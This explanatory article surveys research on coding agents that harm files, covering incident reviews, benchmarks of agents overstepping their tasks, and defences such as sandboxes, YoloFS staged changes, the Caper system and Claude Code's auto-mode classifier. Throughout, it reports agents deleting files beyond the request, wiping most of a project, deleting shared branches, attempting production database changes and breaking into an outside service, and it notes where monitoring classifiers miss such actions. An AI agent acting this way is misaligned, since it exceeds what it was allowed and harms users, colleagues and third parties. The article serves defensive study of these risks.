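Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports, most of them from GitHub, covered 13 agent products. They described 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files it had been asked to rename. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 cases, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give them enough information to judge. A report could have more than one cause. The review also lists 41 reports in which a sandbox suited the work poorly because it blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests, or left files inside the boundary unprotected. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so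 that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, where a sandbox could have helped. Among losses reported in enough detail to tell whether the user could recover, 40% were at least partly permanent.

The review shows how agents cause harm but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a small mistake. Claude Code's 97 reports, the most for any product, may partly reflect its popularity. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the whole set and reviewed its labels.

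Testing agents on prepared tasks makes it possible to calculate how often they do more than they were asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in folders containing things they should leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords has gone beyond its task, even though nobody attacked it. A sandbox that allows writes to that folder would not prevent the deletion.

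Qu and colleagues tested how often AI agents go beyond what they are allowed to do. In one experiment, Claude Code ran a model called GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios. The agent never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. A survey by Rashidi gives 17.1% as the highest rate, but the original paper reports 21.1% for another model without the statement.

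Across the main benchmark's 500 scenarios, rates of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the software around the model made a large difference. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

These rates don't estimate everyday risk, because Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would tempt a careless agent and disabled the agents' permission checks. When they varied other features of the scenarios as well, removing the statement of scope raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. In a check of 50 results, a human reviewer disagreed with about a quarter of the violations that the automatic scoring had found.

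### Defaults and fixed boundaries

Turning the sandbox on by default would protect people who have never thought about using one. Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding agents and found that Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code made it optional, and OpenCode had none. But Codex and Cursor offered to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, so the default protected users only until they accepted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the host or the network breaks the isolation.

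An administrator can set a boundary that users cannot override. Anthropic recommends such a boundary for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, and lets companies restrict which folders Claude Cowork may open. The boundary also still applies when the user is tired or has been fooled. However, the administrator has to predict what every task will need. Zhong and colleagues found rigid policies among the causes in 130 of their 290 reports. Some policies were too loose, and others were so strict that users looked for ways around them. Individual developers are usually their own administrators, so they can easily remove a boundary they have set.

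Administrators can also use these controls to loosen restrictions. Garner Health, for example, used them to make automatic approval the default for all 550 employees. Attackers should not be able to do the same, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings cannot turn on automatic approval or bypass permission checks.

### Changes that can be undone

If users can undo an agent's changes, they don't have to approve each command in advance. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files as they were. The agent sees the changed versions, so it can keep working. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. Reading a secret cannot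 be undone, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in a separate store, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user.

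*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS independently with a different model. It extended the original YoloFS tasks to 102 in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Harm occurred in 35.3% of tasks with YoloFS and 71.6% with no protection. The agent reversed the changes in 66 tasks and left them alone in 36, of which 33 ended in harm. These results appear to leave out the user's final review, and so to understate what the whole system could prevent. On another benchmark, which includes leaked credentials, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval step. That difference is small enough to be chance, but rolling back files can't recover a password the agent has already sent.

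Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a short report of what the command did to a separate model, which decides whether to keep the result. On the 102 tasks, Caper reduced harm to 7.8%, and it blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The benchmarks did not include attackers who adapt to the system, for instance with a tool that is harmless until it runs outside the copy.

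### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the files or web pages the agent has read, which makes it harder to influence with injected text. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about them. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

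Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but these rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic says the classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions, based on 52 real cases, of which it missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

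*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 128 tasks with vague instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files must stay.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Approved on re-check, original request | Approved on re-check, limits stated |
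|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. A classifier can't reliably enforce a limit it hasn't been given, which explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's test with clearly dangerous commands. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the samples are small, and Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answers, while real users would have to think of them in advance.

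The remedies protect against different events.

| Event | Sandbox on by default | Administrator's boundary | Staged changes | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ruins a file in the project | Allowed | Usually allowed | User can undo it | Direct edits skip the check |
| Agent sends a private file to a stranger | Blocked unless an exception opens a route | Blocked if the policy closes every route | Cannot be undone | Usually blocked |
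| Agent deletes a colleague's work on a shared server | Blocked unless the agent can connect | Blocked if the policy excludes that server | Cannot be undone | Depends on how clear the request was |
| User grants a careless exception | Protection weakens | Boundary holds | Files stay recoverable | Some broad rules ignored |

Classifiers and sandboxes can also be combined. For example, a classifier can approve requests to cross a sandbox's boundary, while the sandbox limits what a wrong decision about any other command can expose. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026, but it advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

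### Who bears the loss

Some access is valuable enough to justify considerable risk. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine and makes its developers more productive. As agents take on work that once needed a team, withholding access means giving up more. Anthropic reports that auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may already have been more productive. Weighing value against risk can also favour restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great.

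In the simplest analysis, access is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. But the person who decides may bear only part of that loss. Suppose access to a shared server is worth $500 a year to a developer and carries a 1% yearly chance of an accident that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the access isn't worth the risk overall. If other people would bear 80% of the loss, though, the developer's expected share is only $200, and granting access looks worthwhile to the developer.

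In Anthropic's incident log, agents deleted shared branches of code and tried to change a production database. In another example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else. Prasakis is also concerned about outsiders, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI configured its sandboxes.

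Refusing an agent access can also harm others, for example by delaying a security fix that many people need. But the developer who wants the fix is in a poor position to judge whether it justifies the risk to a colleague's files. The server's owner can give the agent an account that cannot delete other people's work, whatever the developer approves.
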